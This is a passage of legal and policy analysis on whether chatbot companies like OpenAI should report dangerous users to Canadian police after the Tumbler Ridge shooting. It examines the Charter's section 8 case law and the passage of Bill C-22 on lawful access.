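Parliament would have to judge a reporting duty by its effect on every user, not just on one who went on to kill. Dangerous users are so rare that even accurate software will mostly flag harmless people. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 10 million Canadians use a chatbot in a year and 10 of them reveal a real intention to attack someone. Suppose also that the software catches nine of those 10 and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the other users, and that human reviewers then recognize eight of the nine and clear 99 percent of the harmless people flagged.

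| | Dangerous users | Harmless users |
|---|---|---|
| Use the chatbot | 10 | About 10 million |
| Flagged by software | 9 | About 10,000 |
| Reported to police after human review | 8 | About 100 |

If the company sent every flagged account straight to the police, they would have 10,000 reports to check in a year, and only about 1 in 1,100 would involve a real threat. If people reviewed the accounts first, the police would have 108 reports, and about 7 percent would involve a real threat. About 100 reports would still be about innocent people, but a national police force could probably look into each case.

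Now suppose that companies over-report out of fear of penalties, as Hannaford predicts. Their reviewers report all nine dangerous users, but also 1,000 harmless ones. The police would receive 901 more reports than before, only one of them about a dangerous person. Less than 1 percent of all reports would concern dangerous users, and officers might start to treat the reports as routine. Over-reporting could make the duty less effective as well as more intrusive.

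Police records could help officers decide which reports to check first. Suppose that four of the eight dangerous users in the table, but only two of the 100 harmless ones, had a police record of a gun seizure, like the one at Van Rootselaar's home. Of the six reports that matched such a record, four would be about dangerous users. A report about her could have stood out if the police had connected it to her file.

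The results depend heavily on the assumed number of dangerous users. If there were 100 instead of 10, with the same error rates, about 44 percent of the reviewed reports would be about users who were actually dangerous.

Hannaford asks only about the attack that happened, and one case is a poor basis for judging a rule that would cover millions of people. The Tumbler Ridge shooting became a subject of national debate because OpenAI didn't call the police and eight people died. The public might never hear about a case where a company's call led officers to take a teenager's rifle away in time, or about harmless users whom the police questioned over something they had typed.

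## Does the Charter protect conversations with a chatbot?

Even a reporting duty that prevented attacks could be unconstitutional. Hannaford warns in his executive summary that responses to Tumbler Ridge "may violate" the right against unreasonable search and seizure, but in his conclusion he treats the violation as certain. He spends less than a page on the case law and cites four Supreme Court judgments. All four support his argument to some degree, but none is about a company that reports a customer on its own initiative, and he leaves out the limits the judges set.

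### The section 8 test

Section 8 usually comes up at a criminal trial, when the accused asks the judge to exclude evidence. The judge has to decide three things:

1. Did the state search for something or seize it?
2. Did the accused reasonably expect privacy in what the state obtained?
3. Was the intrusion reasonable?

The first two overlap because a search is by definition state conduct that invades a reasonable expectation of privacy, as the Manitoba Law Journal article *Reasonable Expectation of Privacy* explains. Judges decide whether the expectation was reasonable by looking at all the circumstances, including where the search took place, how much the information could reveal about the person's life, and how much control the person had over that information.

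Courts presume that a search without a warrant is unreasonable. Prosecutors can rebut that presumption by showing that a law authorized the search, the law was reasonable, and the police carried out the search reasonably. The Charter statement for Bill C-34 adds that such a law must intrude on privacy no more than reasonably necessary.

A Charter violation doesn't automatically keep the evidence out of court. The judge weighs how seriously the police misbehaved, how badly the search affected the accused, and the public's interest in a trial on the merits.

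### The four cases Hannaford cites

*R. v. Duarte* (1990), also called *R. v. Sanelli, Duarte and Fasciano*, began with a cocaine investigation in Ontario. Police rented an apartment for an informer who was working with an undercover officer, and hid recording equipment in it. The informer and the officer had agreed to the recording, but Duarte did not know about it. The Supreme Court held that the police had needed a warrant. It still admitted the evidence and dismissed Duarte's appeal, according to a summary of the case.

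*The charter of rights of participant surveillance*, by the legal research company Alexi, quotes the judges as writing that the Charter does not protect people against "a poor choice of friends". Under their reasoning, an informer may repeat a conversation to the police, but the state may not secretly record it without a warrant.

Hannaford relies most on *Duarte*, which he reads as barring the state from using intermediaries to get what it could not lawfully obtain itself. That reading is fair when the police arrange a recording, but the judgment doesn't stop anyone from going to the police unprompted. A chatbot company fits neither situation neatly, because it can give the police an exact transcript, which is as revealing as a tape, but it made the transcript for its own purposes.

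In *R. v. Spencer* (2014), police had an IP address that someone had used to download child pornography. Without a court order, they asked the internet provider, Shaw, who the customer was. Shaw identified Matthew Spencer's sister, whose connection he was using. The Court held that the request was a search because it linked a particular person to things he had done online anonymously. It admitted the evidence anyway, since the crimes were serious and the police had reasonably believed they were acting lawfully.

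Hannaford cites *Spencer* for the idea that privacy includes control over personal information and that anonymity is central to it. The judgment broadly supports him, but the paragraph he cites limits the principle. In it, Justice Thomas Cromwell wrote that recognizing an interest in anonymity "falls short of recognizing any 'right' to anonymity". He added that the police had ample information to get a court order for the customer's name.

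Hannaford also leaves out a passage directly relevant to OpenAI. Cromwell wrote that "entirely different considerations may apply" when a provider detects illegal activity itself and chooses to report it.

*R. v. Marakah* (2017) concerned text messages about illegal gun sales that Nour Marakah had sent to an accomplice, Andrew Winchester. Police searched Winchester's iPhone without a valid warrant about two hours after arresting him. The majority held that Marakah could reasonably expect privacy in the conversation, even though Winchester had a copy and could have shown it to anyone. It excluded the messages and acquitted Marakah. Two judges dissented.

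This is probably Hannaford's best precedent, since it means people don't lose their privacy rights just because someone else holds their words. But he goes too far when he says people keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in their electronic communications. Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin wrote that whether the expectation is reasonable depends on the facts, and she distinguished private texts from social media posts and crowded chat rooms. A conversation with a chatbot is much more like a private text.

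*R. v. Reeves* (2018) was about a computer in a family home, though Hannaford pairs it with *Marakah* as a case about communications that pass through other people's systems. Reeves's spouse reported seeing what she thought was child pornography on the computer they shared. An officer took the computer with her consent but without a warrant. According to the Court's summary, *Case in Brief* (2018), one user of a shared device can't waive the other's Charter rights.

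*Reeves* would help Hannaford more if he used it for that point. If a spouse can't consent to a seizure for her partner, OpenAI probably can't consent for its users. But the Court faulted what the police did after the spouse contacted them, and she remained free to make the report.

### Bykovets and the privacy of an IP address

Hannaford doesn't discuss *R. v. Bykovets* (2024), although it is more recent and closer to his subject. Police investigating fraudulent gift card purchases asked Moneris, a payment processor, for information, and it voluntarily gave them two IP addresses (Novakowski, 2024, *Supreme Court split on IP address privacy*).

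According to the law firm AHBL's *Protecting Privacy in Online Investigations*, the lower courts saw no problem because, in their view, an IP address alone reveals nothing about how a person lives. The Supreme Court disagreed, set aside the conviction and ordered a new trial. Police now generally need a judge's approval to get an IP address from a company, even if the company is willing to provide it.

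The Court's *Case in Brief* (2024) records a five-to-four vote, so the reasoning could be vulnerable if the Court's membership changes. For now, the reasoning considerably strengthens Hannaford's position, because a judge who protects an IP address could hardly refuse to protect the questions someone typed over the same connection.

### When police demand chats from a company

If the RCMP suspected a man of planning an attack and asked OpenAI for his conversations, a court would very probably call that a search. The chats might cover his health, his marriage and his politics, and he would have typed them in a private account.

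The closest precedent is *R. v. Jones* (2017), which the Supreme Court decided on the same day as *Marakah*. Police had used a production order, a court order that compels a company to hand over records, to get text messages from a phone company. The Court held that Jones could reasonably expect privacy in the stored messages, but it found the order lawful and upheld his convictions. The state can therefore still get such messages by going to a judge. The Canadian Internet Policy and Public Interest Clinic, which intervened in both cases, concluded in *R v Marakah & R v Jones* (2017) that the state can't bypass the Charter by directing its search to a service provider.

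A prosecutor could argue that chatbot conversations differ from text messages because the user is writing to the company's own system, whereas the phone company in *Jones* held the texts only because it was delivering them to someone else. But Marakah still had a claim to privacy in his texts even though Winchester was their intended recipient.

A better argument against Charter protection is based on the terms of service. If OpenAI warns users that staff may read their chats and alert the police, users have less reason to expect secrecy. In *Spencer*, Shaw's terms also allowed it to cooperate with police investigations. The Court treated such terms as relevant but not decisive, and urged caution with standard contracts that customers can't negotiate. OpenAI's warning would weaken a user's claim but not defeat it.

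No Canadian court appears to have settled whether the Charter protects conversations with a chatbot as of early December 2026. The Tumbler Ridge shooting is unlikely to produce a ruling on the shooter's chats, because Van Rootselaar is dead and a section 8 claim belongs to the person whose privacy the state invaded.

If the courts follow *Jones*, police will normally need a production order to get the content of chats, which requires reasonable grounds to believe that someone has committed or will commit a crime. Bill C-22 would set a lower standard for subscriber information. In an emergency, police can sometimes act without an order.

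### When a company volunteers them

In June 2025, by contrast, OpenAI's own staff found the chats without a government request. Section 8 did not restrict the staff from reading them, but it is less clear what the police may do with chats that a company reports to them.

*R. v. Buhay* (2003) suggests an answer. Security guards at a Winnipeg bus depot smelled marijuana in a rented locker, had it opened and called the police. The Supreme Court held that the guards were not acting for the state. Their discovery gave the police a reason to seek a warrant, but the police still needed to get one before taking the drugs. Because they didn't, they violated section 8, and the Court excluded the evidence.

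McLachlin took a similar approach in *Marakah* when she imagined a victim telling police about threatening texts. She assumed, without deciding, that section 8 applies when officers read messages that someone else volunteers, and she advised officers to get a warrant before reading them. Under this approach, a chatbot company could tell the police which user it was concerned about and why, and the police could then ask a judge for access to the chats.

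Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre writes in the Epoch Times that he fears companies' reports will give police private conversations they would otherwise need a judge's approval to see. The Supreme Court could largely prevent that by adopting McLachlin's assumption as a rule, but it has not yet done so.

The Charter may not cover a company's decision to hand over a user's data unless the company was acting as an agent of the state. Hannaford is wrong in law to write that "the result is the same" whether the state invades someone's privacy or a company hands the data over, though the user may be equally embarrassed either way.

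### When a company becomes an agent of the state

The usual test for whether someone acted as a state agent comes from *R. v. Broyles* (1991), in which police sent a murder suspect's friend to visit him in jail with a hidden recorder. Judges ask whether the exchange would have happened in the same way without the state's involvement. The friend would not have gone in with a recorder to question the suspect if the police had not arranged it, so he was their agent.

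By that test, OpenAI was not an agent when it reviewed Van Rootselaar's account under its own rule. If its employees had called the RCMP, they would have done so on their own initiative.

The answer might have changed after the shooting, when AI minister Evan Solomon asked OpenAI to reconsider a year of flagged messages. If OpenAI reported an old chat only because of that request, the user's lawyer could argue that OpenAI would not have made the report without the government. Solomon had no legal power to compel the review, but the police in *Broyles* had not compelled the friend either.

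The Charter can also apply when a company has a standing arrangement to share data with police. In *R. v. Orlandis-Habsburgo* (2017), an electricity company had been sharing customers' consumption data with police who were looking for marijuana growers. Ontario's Court of Appeal held that section 8 applied because the company and the police were working together. Section 8 could also apply if a chatbot company regularly sent the RCMP batches of suspicious accounts and adjusted its filters to suit what investigators found useful.

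Hannaford's warning that companies would be "deputized" therefore has a basis in law, though he doesn't set out the test. The advisory guidelines in Bill C-34 would be a difficult case, since a company might report users mainly because a federal regulator had said it should.

### What privacy law lets companies disclose

Companies must also obey the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), the federal privacy law for the private sector. It generally forbids them to disclose personal information without the person's consent, but several exceptions matter here:

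- A company may comply with a warrant, subpoena or court order.
- It may answer a government institution that has "lawful authority" to obtain the information. In *Spencer* the Supreme Court held that a simple request from the police doesn't meet this condition.
- It may go to the authorities on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the information relates to a crime that somebody has committed, is committing or is about to commit.
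- In an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security, it may tell anyone who needs the information. It must then inform the person concerned in writing without delay.

These exceptions permit disclosure but don't require it. They also weaken Hannaford's prediction of over-reporting. A remote suspicion is neither an emergency nor reasonable grounds to believe that a crime is about to happen, so a company that reported on that basis would probably break the law. PIPEDA may have given OpenAI a reason to be cautious about reporting in June 2025, since the company's reviewers saw no imminent planning.

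But PIPEDA is a weak restraint. The federal privacy commissioner can investigate a complaint and recommend changes but can't impose a fine. The act also allows any disclosure that another law requires, so if Parliament created a broad reporting duty, the chats it covered would lose most of this protection.

### When a statute compels disclosure

A law that ordered companies to send chats to the police would probably decide the question of agency in Hannaford's favour, because the companies would be acting on Parliament's orders. Section 8 would then very likely apply.

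The government's best reply is that section 8 forbids only unreasonable searches. Hannaford himself writes that the constitution requires state intrusions to be "carefully limited, authorized, and justified". A statute can authorize and limit an intrusion, and preventing a massacre is a strong justification.

The difficulty would be the lack of a judge. Since *Hunter v. Southam* (1984), the Supreme Court has normally expected police to get approval from a judge or other neutral person before they search. It makes exceptions for emergencies. In *R. v. Tse* (2012), police had used a Criminal Code power to intercept calls without a warrant during a suspected kidnapping. The Court accepted that Parliament could allow this to prevent serious and imminent harm, but it struck the provision down because it didn't require anyone to tell the people whose calls police had intercepted, even afterwards.

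A duty to send chats in a real emergency, with notice to the user once the danger had passed, would therefore have a good chance of surviving a Charter challenge. Hannaford proposes a similar limit on state access, but he would also require a warrant. A duty to send every chat that seemed suspicious, with no time limit and no notice, would be much harder to defend.

### What existing reporting duties show

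Canadian law already requires many private organizations to report people without a warrant:

| Who must report | What triggers the duty | What they report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet services | Reasonable grounds to believe that somebody used the service for a child sexual abuse material offence | That fact | Police |
| Banks | Reasonable grounds to suspect that a transaction is linked to money laundering or terrorist financing | Details of the client and the transaction | FINTRAC, the federal financial intelligence agency |
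| Ontario hospitals | Treating someone for a gunshot wound | The patient's name, if known, and the hospital's name and location | Police |

These laws make it hard to argue that a reporting duty is unconstitutional merely because it is compulsory, but they don't prove that any particular duty is valid. The Supreme Court does not appear to have ruled on whether the internet reporting law, which dates from 2011, complies with section 8. In 2015 the Court struck down parts of the money-laundering law as they applied to lawyers, partly because searches of law offices could expose clients' privileged files. Chatbot users have no such privilege, even if they ask for legal advice or treat the chatbot as a therapist.

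These laws require hospitals to report wounds and internet services to report suspected past crimes. A duty to report dangerous chatbot users would require companies to predict crimes, a difference that matters under section 8. In the hypothetical example of 10 million users, only about 7 percent of the reviewed reports involved a real threat, well short of the reasonable probability that police normally need to show to get the content of someone's messages.

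A report about a chatbot conversation would also reveal more than a bank's report of a transfer or a hospital's report of an injury. The chat log might include a user's account of a miscarriage or a failing marriage along with the alarming passage.

Monitoring is another difference. The 2011 law expressly does not require internet services to look for illegal material. Bill C-34 has a similar general rule, but reliable reporting would need software that checks everyone's chats. If Parliament required that monitoring, a court might treat it as a search of millions of people nobody suspected of anything.

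The 2011 law is also a possible model for reducing these problems. As Parliament passed it, a company that notified the police had to preserve the related data for 21 days, which gave the police time to go to a judge. A similar law for chatbots could require the company to name the user, briefly explain its concern, and keep the chats. The police would check their own records and apply for an order if they found enough. An earlier gun seizure, like the one at Van Rootselaar's home, might well help persuade a judge.

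Hannaford never considers such a duty, although it would keep the warrant requirement he wants for the chats themselves. It would still intrude on privacy, because even a short notice would link a named person to private online activity, which can be a search in itself under *Spencer*. The government would have to justify sending the notice without a judge's approval, most easily by limiting the duty to serious threats.

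The federal cabinet could ask the Supreme Court for an opinion on such a law before it took effect. Otherwise, courts would probably not rule on it until prosecutors used a reported chat against someone who challenged it, or a group like the Justice Centre challenged the law directly.

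## Bill C-22 and police access to data held by AI companies

The courts have not yet decided how the Charter applies to chatbots, but Parliament is already changing the rules for police who want data from companies. Although nobody presented Bill C-22 as a response to mass shootings, Hannaford includes it in his report because the bill's definition of an "electronic service provider" is broad enough to cover OpenAI. He also thinks the bill would let police see users' data on weaker evidence.

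Bill C-22 couldn't have alerted the RCMP to Jesse Van Rootselaar in June 2025. Its powers help police who already have an account, an IP address or a name to ask about, and at that point only OpenAI knew about her chats. But if a company reported a user, or police suspected one on their own, the bill would determine much of what police could find out next.

Hannaford traces federal attempts at "lawful access" legislation back to 2005. The Deep Dive's *Why Bill C-22 Still Gives Police Warrantless Reach* recounts that the present government first tried in Bill C-2, the Strong Borders Act, which combined police access to data with border security, asylum and immigration. CTV News' *Bill would ease police, spy service access to online subscriber info* (2026) reports that civil liberties groups objected strongly, and that in March 2026 the government introduced a separate bill, C-22, that was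 narrower overall. However, Bill C-22 added a power to make companies retain metadata, which Geist (2026) pointed out that month was not in Bill C-2.

### Orders for subscriber information

Parliament of Canada's *Bill C-22* (2026), as introduced on 12 March, has two main parts. Part 1 mostly changes the Criminal Code. Its most important addition is a production order for subscriber information. A judge or justice of the peace could order anyone "who provides services to the public" to provide all the subscriber information connected with, for example, a particular email address. The police would need reasonable grounds to suspect that somebody has committed or will commit an offence, and that the information will help them investigate it.

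The bill defines subscriber information to include the type of service and the devices used, as well as a customer's name and account details. Orders for this information could apply to OpenAI because it clearly provides services to the public. They don't depend on the definition of an electronic service provider, which belongs to Part 2. Fasken's *The Government of Canada Introduces Bill C-22* (2026), a law firm's note, confirms that the government kept the broad "services to the public" wording from Bill C-2. In November, senators discussed whether that wording would cover daycare centres.

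Hannaford is right that the bill would lower the standard for subscriber information. Since *Spencer* ended informal requests, police have usually needed a general production order, which requires grounds to believe.

He is wrong to say the same about metadata. Since 2014, the Criminal Code has had a separate order for "transmission data", which is roughly its term for metadata about a communication. Police can already get this data with only grounds to suspect, and the bill does not change that standard.

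Hannaford's report also states that judges could issue "search warrants based on the possibility of a crime occurring". The bill lowers the standard for a production order, but a search warrant, which lets officers enter a home and take a laptop, would still require grounds to believe. The report's claim makes the bill seem far more intrusive than it is.

Hannaford also overlooks a new power that would have supported his argument. An officer could demand, without a judge's approval, that a telecommunications company confirm whether it serves a particular customer, account or IP address. The officer would need grounds to suspect an offence, and could bar the company from disclosing the demand for up to a year if disclosure would jeopardize the investigation. A chatbot company is probably not a telecommunications company under this provision, but the demand could help police identify a chatbot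 user through their internet provider. He writes that police would still need judicial authorization for the data he discusses, which is true of most of it. The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms (2026) corrected the omission in a July report on privacy, which mentions "new warrantless demands for information".

### What police could learn about a ChatGPT user

Suppose a man writes on a gaming forum that his old employer, a warehouse in Regina, "will get what's coming". He also posts a screenshot of ChatGPT answering a question about when the warehouse changes shifts, with his account's email address visible. An officer who sees the posts thinks he might be planning an attack, but he could also be venting or hoping to meet a former colleague after work. She has grounds to suspect a crime, but not enough to believe one is coming.

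| What the officer wants | Type of order | Standard now | Standard under Bill C-22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| His name, phone number and account details | Production order | Grounds to believe | Grounds to suspect |
| The times of his sessions and the IP addresses he used | Production order | Grounds to suspect | Grounds to suspect |
| His chats | Production order | Grounds to believe | Grounds to believe |
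| The files on his laptop | Search warrant | Grounds to believe | Grounds to believe |

Under the present law, the officer could find out when he used ChatGPT and from which IP address, but she would have trouble getting an order for his name. Under Bill C-22 she could get both, and then look him up in police records. If she found that he had threatened a manager there in the spring and had recently bought a rifle, she might have grounds to believe that he was planning an attack, and a judge could order OpenAI to produce the chats. If she found nothing, she would have no basis for going further, though the police would have his name on file.

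The lower standard can therefore lead police to the content of someone's chats, even though it doesn't apply to that content directly. Whether that is good depends on how often the first step identifies a dangerous person. The bill doesn't require police to notify people whose subscriber information they obtain, so a harmless user might never find out.

In an emergency, the officer could take the subscriber information and transmission data without an order if she had the necessary grounds and it was impracticable to go to a judge first. The bill doesn't extend this power to the chats, for which she would need a general production order. OpenAI could still volunteer the chats under the emergency exception in federal privacy law.

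OpenAI is an American company. The bill would let a judge authorize police, on grounds to suspect, to request subscriber information or transmission data from a foreign company. The company would face no penalty under the bill for refusing. The request would not cover chats, so police might have to go through the American authorities to get them if OpenAI would not accept a Canadian order.

Another provision would let Canada enforce a foreign state's demand, at that state's request, for subscriber information or transmission data held by a person or company in Canada, such as Cohere. A Canadian judge would have to approve the enforcement, on the same low standard. Keeping data with a Canadian company would therefore protect Canadians from foreign governments less than advocates of sovereign AI might assume.

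### Chats that a company volunteers

Hannaford's pages on the bill don't mention the short clause most relevant to Tumbler Ridge. Under that clause, police need no warrant or production order to receive information and act on it if the person who provides it holds it lawfully and either offers it without being asked or is required by law to provide it.

If OpenAI had called the RCMP in June 2025, this clause would have confirmed that the officer who answered could listen, read what the company sent and open an investigation. It would also cover reports made under any future reporting duty. Hannaford fears that companies will pass private chats to police "outside the traditional warrant process", and the bill would expressly let police accept them. The clause would have been a better reason to discuss Bill C-22 in a report on AI than the standard for subscriber information.

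The clause begins "for greater certainty", which is how Parliament usually signals that it is stating what it takes to be existing law. But the Supreme Court has left open whether police need a warrant to read private messages that somebody else volunteers. Parliament can't settle a Charter question by statute, so a judge could still find that reading a long transcript without a warrant violated section 8. Until then, officers would have a law under which they didn't need a warrant. The clause appears to be in the version the House of Commons passed, Parliament of Canada's *Bill C-22* (2026), since the summary in that version still describes it.

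### Duties on electronic service providers

Part 2 would create a separate statute, the Supporting Authorized Access to Information Act. It is meant to ensure that companies can comply when police or the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS), the country's domestic spy agency, present a valid order.

Under Bill C-22, an electronic service provider is anyone who provides an electronic service to people in Canada or does business in Canada. An electronic service is any service that involves creating, recording, storing, processing or transmitting information in digital form, among other things. ChatGPT does nearly all of these, so Hannaford is too cautious in saying the definition would "likely" cover AI companies. A government-run chatbot would be covered too, because the bill counts governments and their agencies as persons.

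*Surveillance By Design* (Geist, 2026) reports that Gary Anandasangaree, the public safety minister, told a Senate committee in early November that the term is "deliberately broad". It also reports that officials at the hearing acknowledged that the bill could apply to AI services and gaming platforms with chat functions.

However, meeting the definition has few immediate consequences. Hannaford writes that the bill "applies to essentially all non-paper communications between all Canadians at all times", which makes it sound as if every provider would have to start collecting data for the police. A provider would have to help test equipment if the minister asked, but the main duties would arise in two other ways.

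Cabinet could regulate "core providers", the classes of provider that it adds to a list. The list was empty when the government introduced the bill. The regulations could require these companies to build systems for extracting a user's data, install equipment that gives police access, and retain metadata for up to a year. Narcity's *MPs get an earful from opponents of 'lawful access' bill* said the list would probably consist of large telecommunications and satellite companies. Diab wrote in *Ottawa Reboots Its Lawful Access Bill* that large platforms such as Google might be on it. When the minister described core providers in November, he named telecommunications, satellite and social media companies, but not AI companies. Cabinet could add AI companies at any time without a vote in Parliament.

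The minister could also impose any of the same duties on a single company by order, whether or not it was a core provider. This seems the more likely way for the duties to apply to OpenAI. The minister would have to hear from the company first, and the Intelligence Commissioner, an independent official who reviews certain national security decisions, would have to find the minister's conclusions reasonable. Under the March text, though, the minister could extend an existing order without another review by the commissioner. The company would not be allowed to tell its users about the order, so Hannaford is right that the bill would let the government keep some of its demands secret from the people affected. However, the minister would have to publish the number of orders each year and information about the types of company that received them.

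Hannaford says that metadata "does not capture the content of communication", but he does not mention that the bill forbids rules requiring core providers to retain anything that would reveal content, web browsing history or social media activities. OpenAI could be required to keep a record that a user was online from 11:15 to 11:50 on a Tuesday night, but not a record of what he asked. Hannaford's concern about metadata also fits a phone company better than a chatbot, because phone records can show whom someone calls and where they go, while a chatbot user only talks to the chatbot. The IP addresses would still give a rough idea of the user's movements, and a record of long sessions at three in the morning might suggest that something was wrong.

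The duty to build access systems could affect chats more than the retention power does. The bill defines access to include the interception of communications, so the minister could order a chatbot company to build a tool that sent police a user's messages as he typed them. Police could use it only if a judge had authorized the interception under the existing rules, but once the tool existed, a thief or a dishonest employee might use it too. The bill excuses a company from any duty that would force it to create a "systemic vulnerability", meaning a security weakness that creates a substantial risk of unauthorized access to protected information. In *Decrypting Bill C-22, Part III*, a post on the University of Calgary's law blog, Lyn, Reardon and Nesbitt (2026) call the resulting systems "backdoors by another name" and consider the safeguard limited.

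### The case for the bill

The government argues that police need the new production order because they often start an investigation with only a username or an IP address, and can't get much further until they know whose it is. In a House of Commons speech published by openparliament.ca, a supporter of the bill said the order would let investigators "act quickly at the start of a case" without going through a process designed for much more sensitive data. A judge would still have to approve the order, and the Government of Canada (2026) promises "strong judicial oversight" in a briefing binder.

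This is a good argument, and existing law strengthens it. Police can already get a record of someone's sessions and IP addresses on grounds to suspect. It is odd that they need stronger grounds to learn the customer's name, which usually reveals less. A witness who wanted several changes to the bill told the House of Commons public safety committee that the suspicion standard was "constitutionally defensible", but objected that companies would have to produce all of a customer's subscriber information even if police needed only part of it. Hannaford doesn't discuss why a name should require stronger grounds than session records. He would rather keep the high standard and speed up the warrant process, which would help an officer who has strong evidence and little time, but not one who needs a name to find out whether there is anything to investigate.

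The government defends Part 2 by arguing that a court order is useless if the company can't carry it out. The same House speech described providers as "not unwilling but unable", because they had never built the systems to respond, and said that some investigations had gone cold as a result. According to The Deep Dive, officials said the interception rules for Canadian telecommunications companies had not been meaningfully updated since the 1990s. The government's binder adds that Part 2 gives police and CSIS no new authority to intercept communications or obtain information. That is accurate as far as legal powers go, but the bill might require a company to retain data it would otherwise have deleted, which police could then obtain.

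Retention also has a practical justification, because a company may delete its records before police know there is a crime to investigate. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI banned the account about eight months before the attack. A rule requiring it to keep session records for a year would have preserved those from June 2025 until the police needed them, while a six-month rule would not. OpenAI did, however, still have the chats themselves.

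Ministers and officials also said that Canada was the only member of the Five Eyes, its intelligence alliance with the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, without such a law. The comparison supports having some law on technical capabilities, but not one this broad. Geist reported from the November hearing that officials acknowledged the bill is worded more broadly than the laws of any comparable country they had examined. The American equivalent, a 1994 statute, applies to telephone and broadband carriers and exempts "information services", a category that would probably include ChatGPT.

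### The case against it

Most critics worry more about Part 2 than about the subscriber information order. Hannaford quotes Geist, who describes mandatory metadata retention as one of the most privacy-invasive tools a government can use because it covers every customer "regardless of whether those users are suspected of anything". A European ruling supports Geist's view. In 2014 the European Union's highest court struck down a directive that had required telecommunications companies to retain metadata about all their customers.

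Geist's criticism became more specific once officials explained what data they wanted. The government's public explanation of the bill describes the metadata as "generally already collected" for purposes such as billing. But according to *The Bill C-22 Surveillance Map* (Geist, 2026), officials told the Senate committee in November that they also wanted some data companies don't always collect, such as the signals between phones and cell towers. Those signals could show where a phone had been months earlier. Geist warned that the result would be a map of the past movements of millions of people. Such a map would also be very useful to a detective trying to find out who was near a murder scene months earlier.

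Other critics object to how much the bill leaves to be decided later. *(Un)forced Errors*, a submission from the University of Toronto research group Citizen Lab, argues that the government could impose any obligation on any electronic service provider, and could potentially use the retention power in the same way. The bill's text supports this, since the minister's orders can contain anything the regulations can. Hannaford complains that AI companies would be "deputized", and ABLawg (2026), the University of Calgary blog, similarly describes the bill as "conscripting private providers" into the state's investigative apparatus.

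Geist (2026) reported in *More Surveillance Demands to Come?* that the government admitted during the April debate that the bill's provisions could be expanded. When a senator asked the minister in November about VPN providers, which hide their customers' IP addresses, he replied that covering other platforms was "not what is immediately envisioned", but that the government wanted the ability to do so as technology developed. An AI company could reasonably take this as a warning that the provisions might later cover it.

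In May, Geist (2026) responded to officials' briefings to journalists by arguing that the officials had failed to make the case for Bill C-22, because its powers go well beyond the targeted needs they described. He called for significant amendments. Hannaford asks Parliament to reject the whole bill, including the parts that even some critics think workable.

### The House of Commons cuts retention to six months

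The bill passed second reading on 20 April (Parliament of Canada, *An Act respecting lawful access*, 2026) and was with the House public safety committee when Hannaford's report came out. The government then used its majority to limit debate. Osman (2026) reported in *Liberals force controversial lawful access bill through the House* that committee MPs voted on amendments until well after midnight.

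One of those amendments cut the maximum retention period from a year to six months. Hannaford's figure of one year was correct when he wrote it, but his footnote cites a paragraph about companies' costs instead of the one on retention.

The House passed the bill on 18 June through a single motion covering several unrelated bills, including one to recognize Arab Heritage Month. MPs agreed to the motion "on division", which means that some opposed it but no vote was recorded. California Insider's *House of Commons to Rise for Summer After Passing Lawful Access Bill* reports that Green Party leader Elizabeth May and the NDP's Jennie Kwan stood to put their opposition on record. Global News' *Liberals dismiss ‘tinfoil hat’ privacy fears as lawful access bill passes* (2026) reports that the Conservatives and other opposition parties had tried to address privacy concerns before the government shut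 down debate.

### The Senate adds a test of necessity

The Senate's national security committee gave critics more time, hearing concerns about the bill from Apple, Google, the Canadian Bar Association and the Canadian Chamber of Commerce. Several police groups wanted the bill passed without further change. According to Geist's *No Compromise* (2026), they opposed a shorter retention period and any requirement that the new duties be "necessary and proportionate". Some told senators they would have preferred to keep the full-year retention period.

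The committee finished on 25 November with 11 amendments. It added the "necessary and proportionate" requirement by 10 votes to 2, with one abstention. It also tightened the definition of a systemic vulnerability (Geist, *Doubling Down on Metadata*, 2026).

Senator Colin Deacon proposed a further limit that would stop the government from making core providers retain metadata "that they do not otherwise collect". Baltej Dhillon, the bill's Senate sponsor, at first said he had no problem with the limit but reversed his position moments later. Officials then warned senators that companies might stop collecting data to avoid having to retain it, and that the limit would undermine one of the bill's main goals. The committee defeated the proposal by 8 votes to 5, and a motion to reopen the question failed on a 6–6 tie.

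Deacon tried again to amend the bill in the full Senate on 2 December. Dhillon suggested different wording, which another senator moved and Deacon accepted, but Dhillon opposed it after meeting with officials. The Senate rejected Deacon's amendment by 38 to 32, with four abstentions, according to *The Bill C-22 Metadata Debate* (Geist, 2026).

The next day, senators voted 49 to 13, with seven abstentions, against Yuen Pau Woo's amendment to protect encryption, and then passed the bill 58 to 6, with three abstentions (Geist, 2026, *I Obviously Believe It Can*). The amendment would have barred the government from using Part 2 to make companies decrypt information or weaken its protection. It would have made little difference to most chatbots, whose operators can already read what users type. But a company that encrypted its stored chats so that even its own staff couldn't open them would have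 had some assurance that it could keep doing so.

### The government's answer to the Senate

On 4 December the minister gave notice of a motion accepting eight of the Senate's amendments in full, six of which had come from the bill's sponsor. According to Geist (2026), in *Removing the Guardrails*, the government wants to reject or cut back the three that passed over the sponsor's objection. It would drop the clearer definition of systemic vulnerability and the requirement to report annually on how often police use subscriber information orders and emergency powers. It would also keep the necessity test for the minister's orders but remove it for cabinet's regulations, including the rules on retaining metadata.

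The government gives two reasons for treating regulations differently. It says the Senate's wording would force it to analyze each obligation separately instead of balancing them together, and that cabinet already has to consider necessity and proportionality when it makes regulations. Geist answers that the government could apply the wording it proposes for ministerial orders to regulations as well. He takes the second reason to refer to the Cabinet Directive on Regulation, a government policy that cabinet could change without going to Parliament. The bill's March text requires cabinet to consider a regulation's effect on privacy, but cabinet could do so and still make a rule broader than necessary.

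The government also gave Deacon's supporters a reason to feel misled. When senators were considering his limit in committee, a Public Safety official told them that the regulations would be looked at "through that lens", meaning the test they had just adopted. The day after the Senate passed the bill, the government gave notice that it wanted to remove the test from regulations.

The result is less bad for AI companies than for phone companies. The minister has not named AI companies as likely core providers, so any duties would probably come from a ministerial order, which the minister could issue only if satisfied that it was necessary and proportionate. That requirement would not apply if cabinet later made AI companies a class of core provider.

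Parliament has only partly addressed Hannaford's objection to the bill. It has halved the maximum retention period, but he wanted no mandatory retention. The version the House passed keeps the broad definition of an electronic service provider, and neither chamber appears to have raised the standard for obtaining subscriber information. The government intends to reject the annual report, which would show whether police were using the lower standard as widely as he fears.

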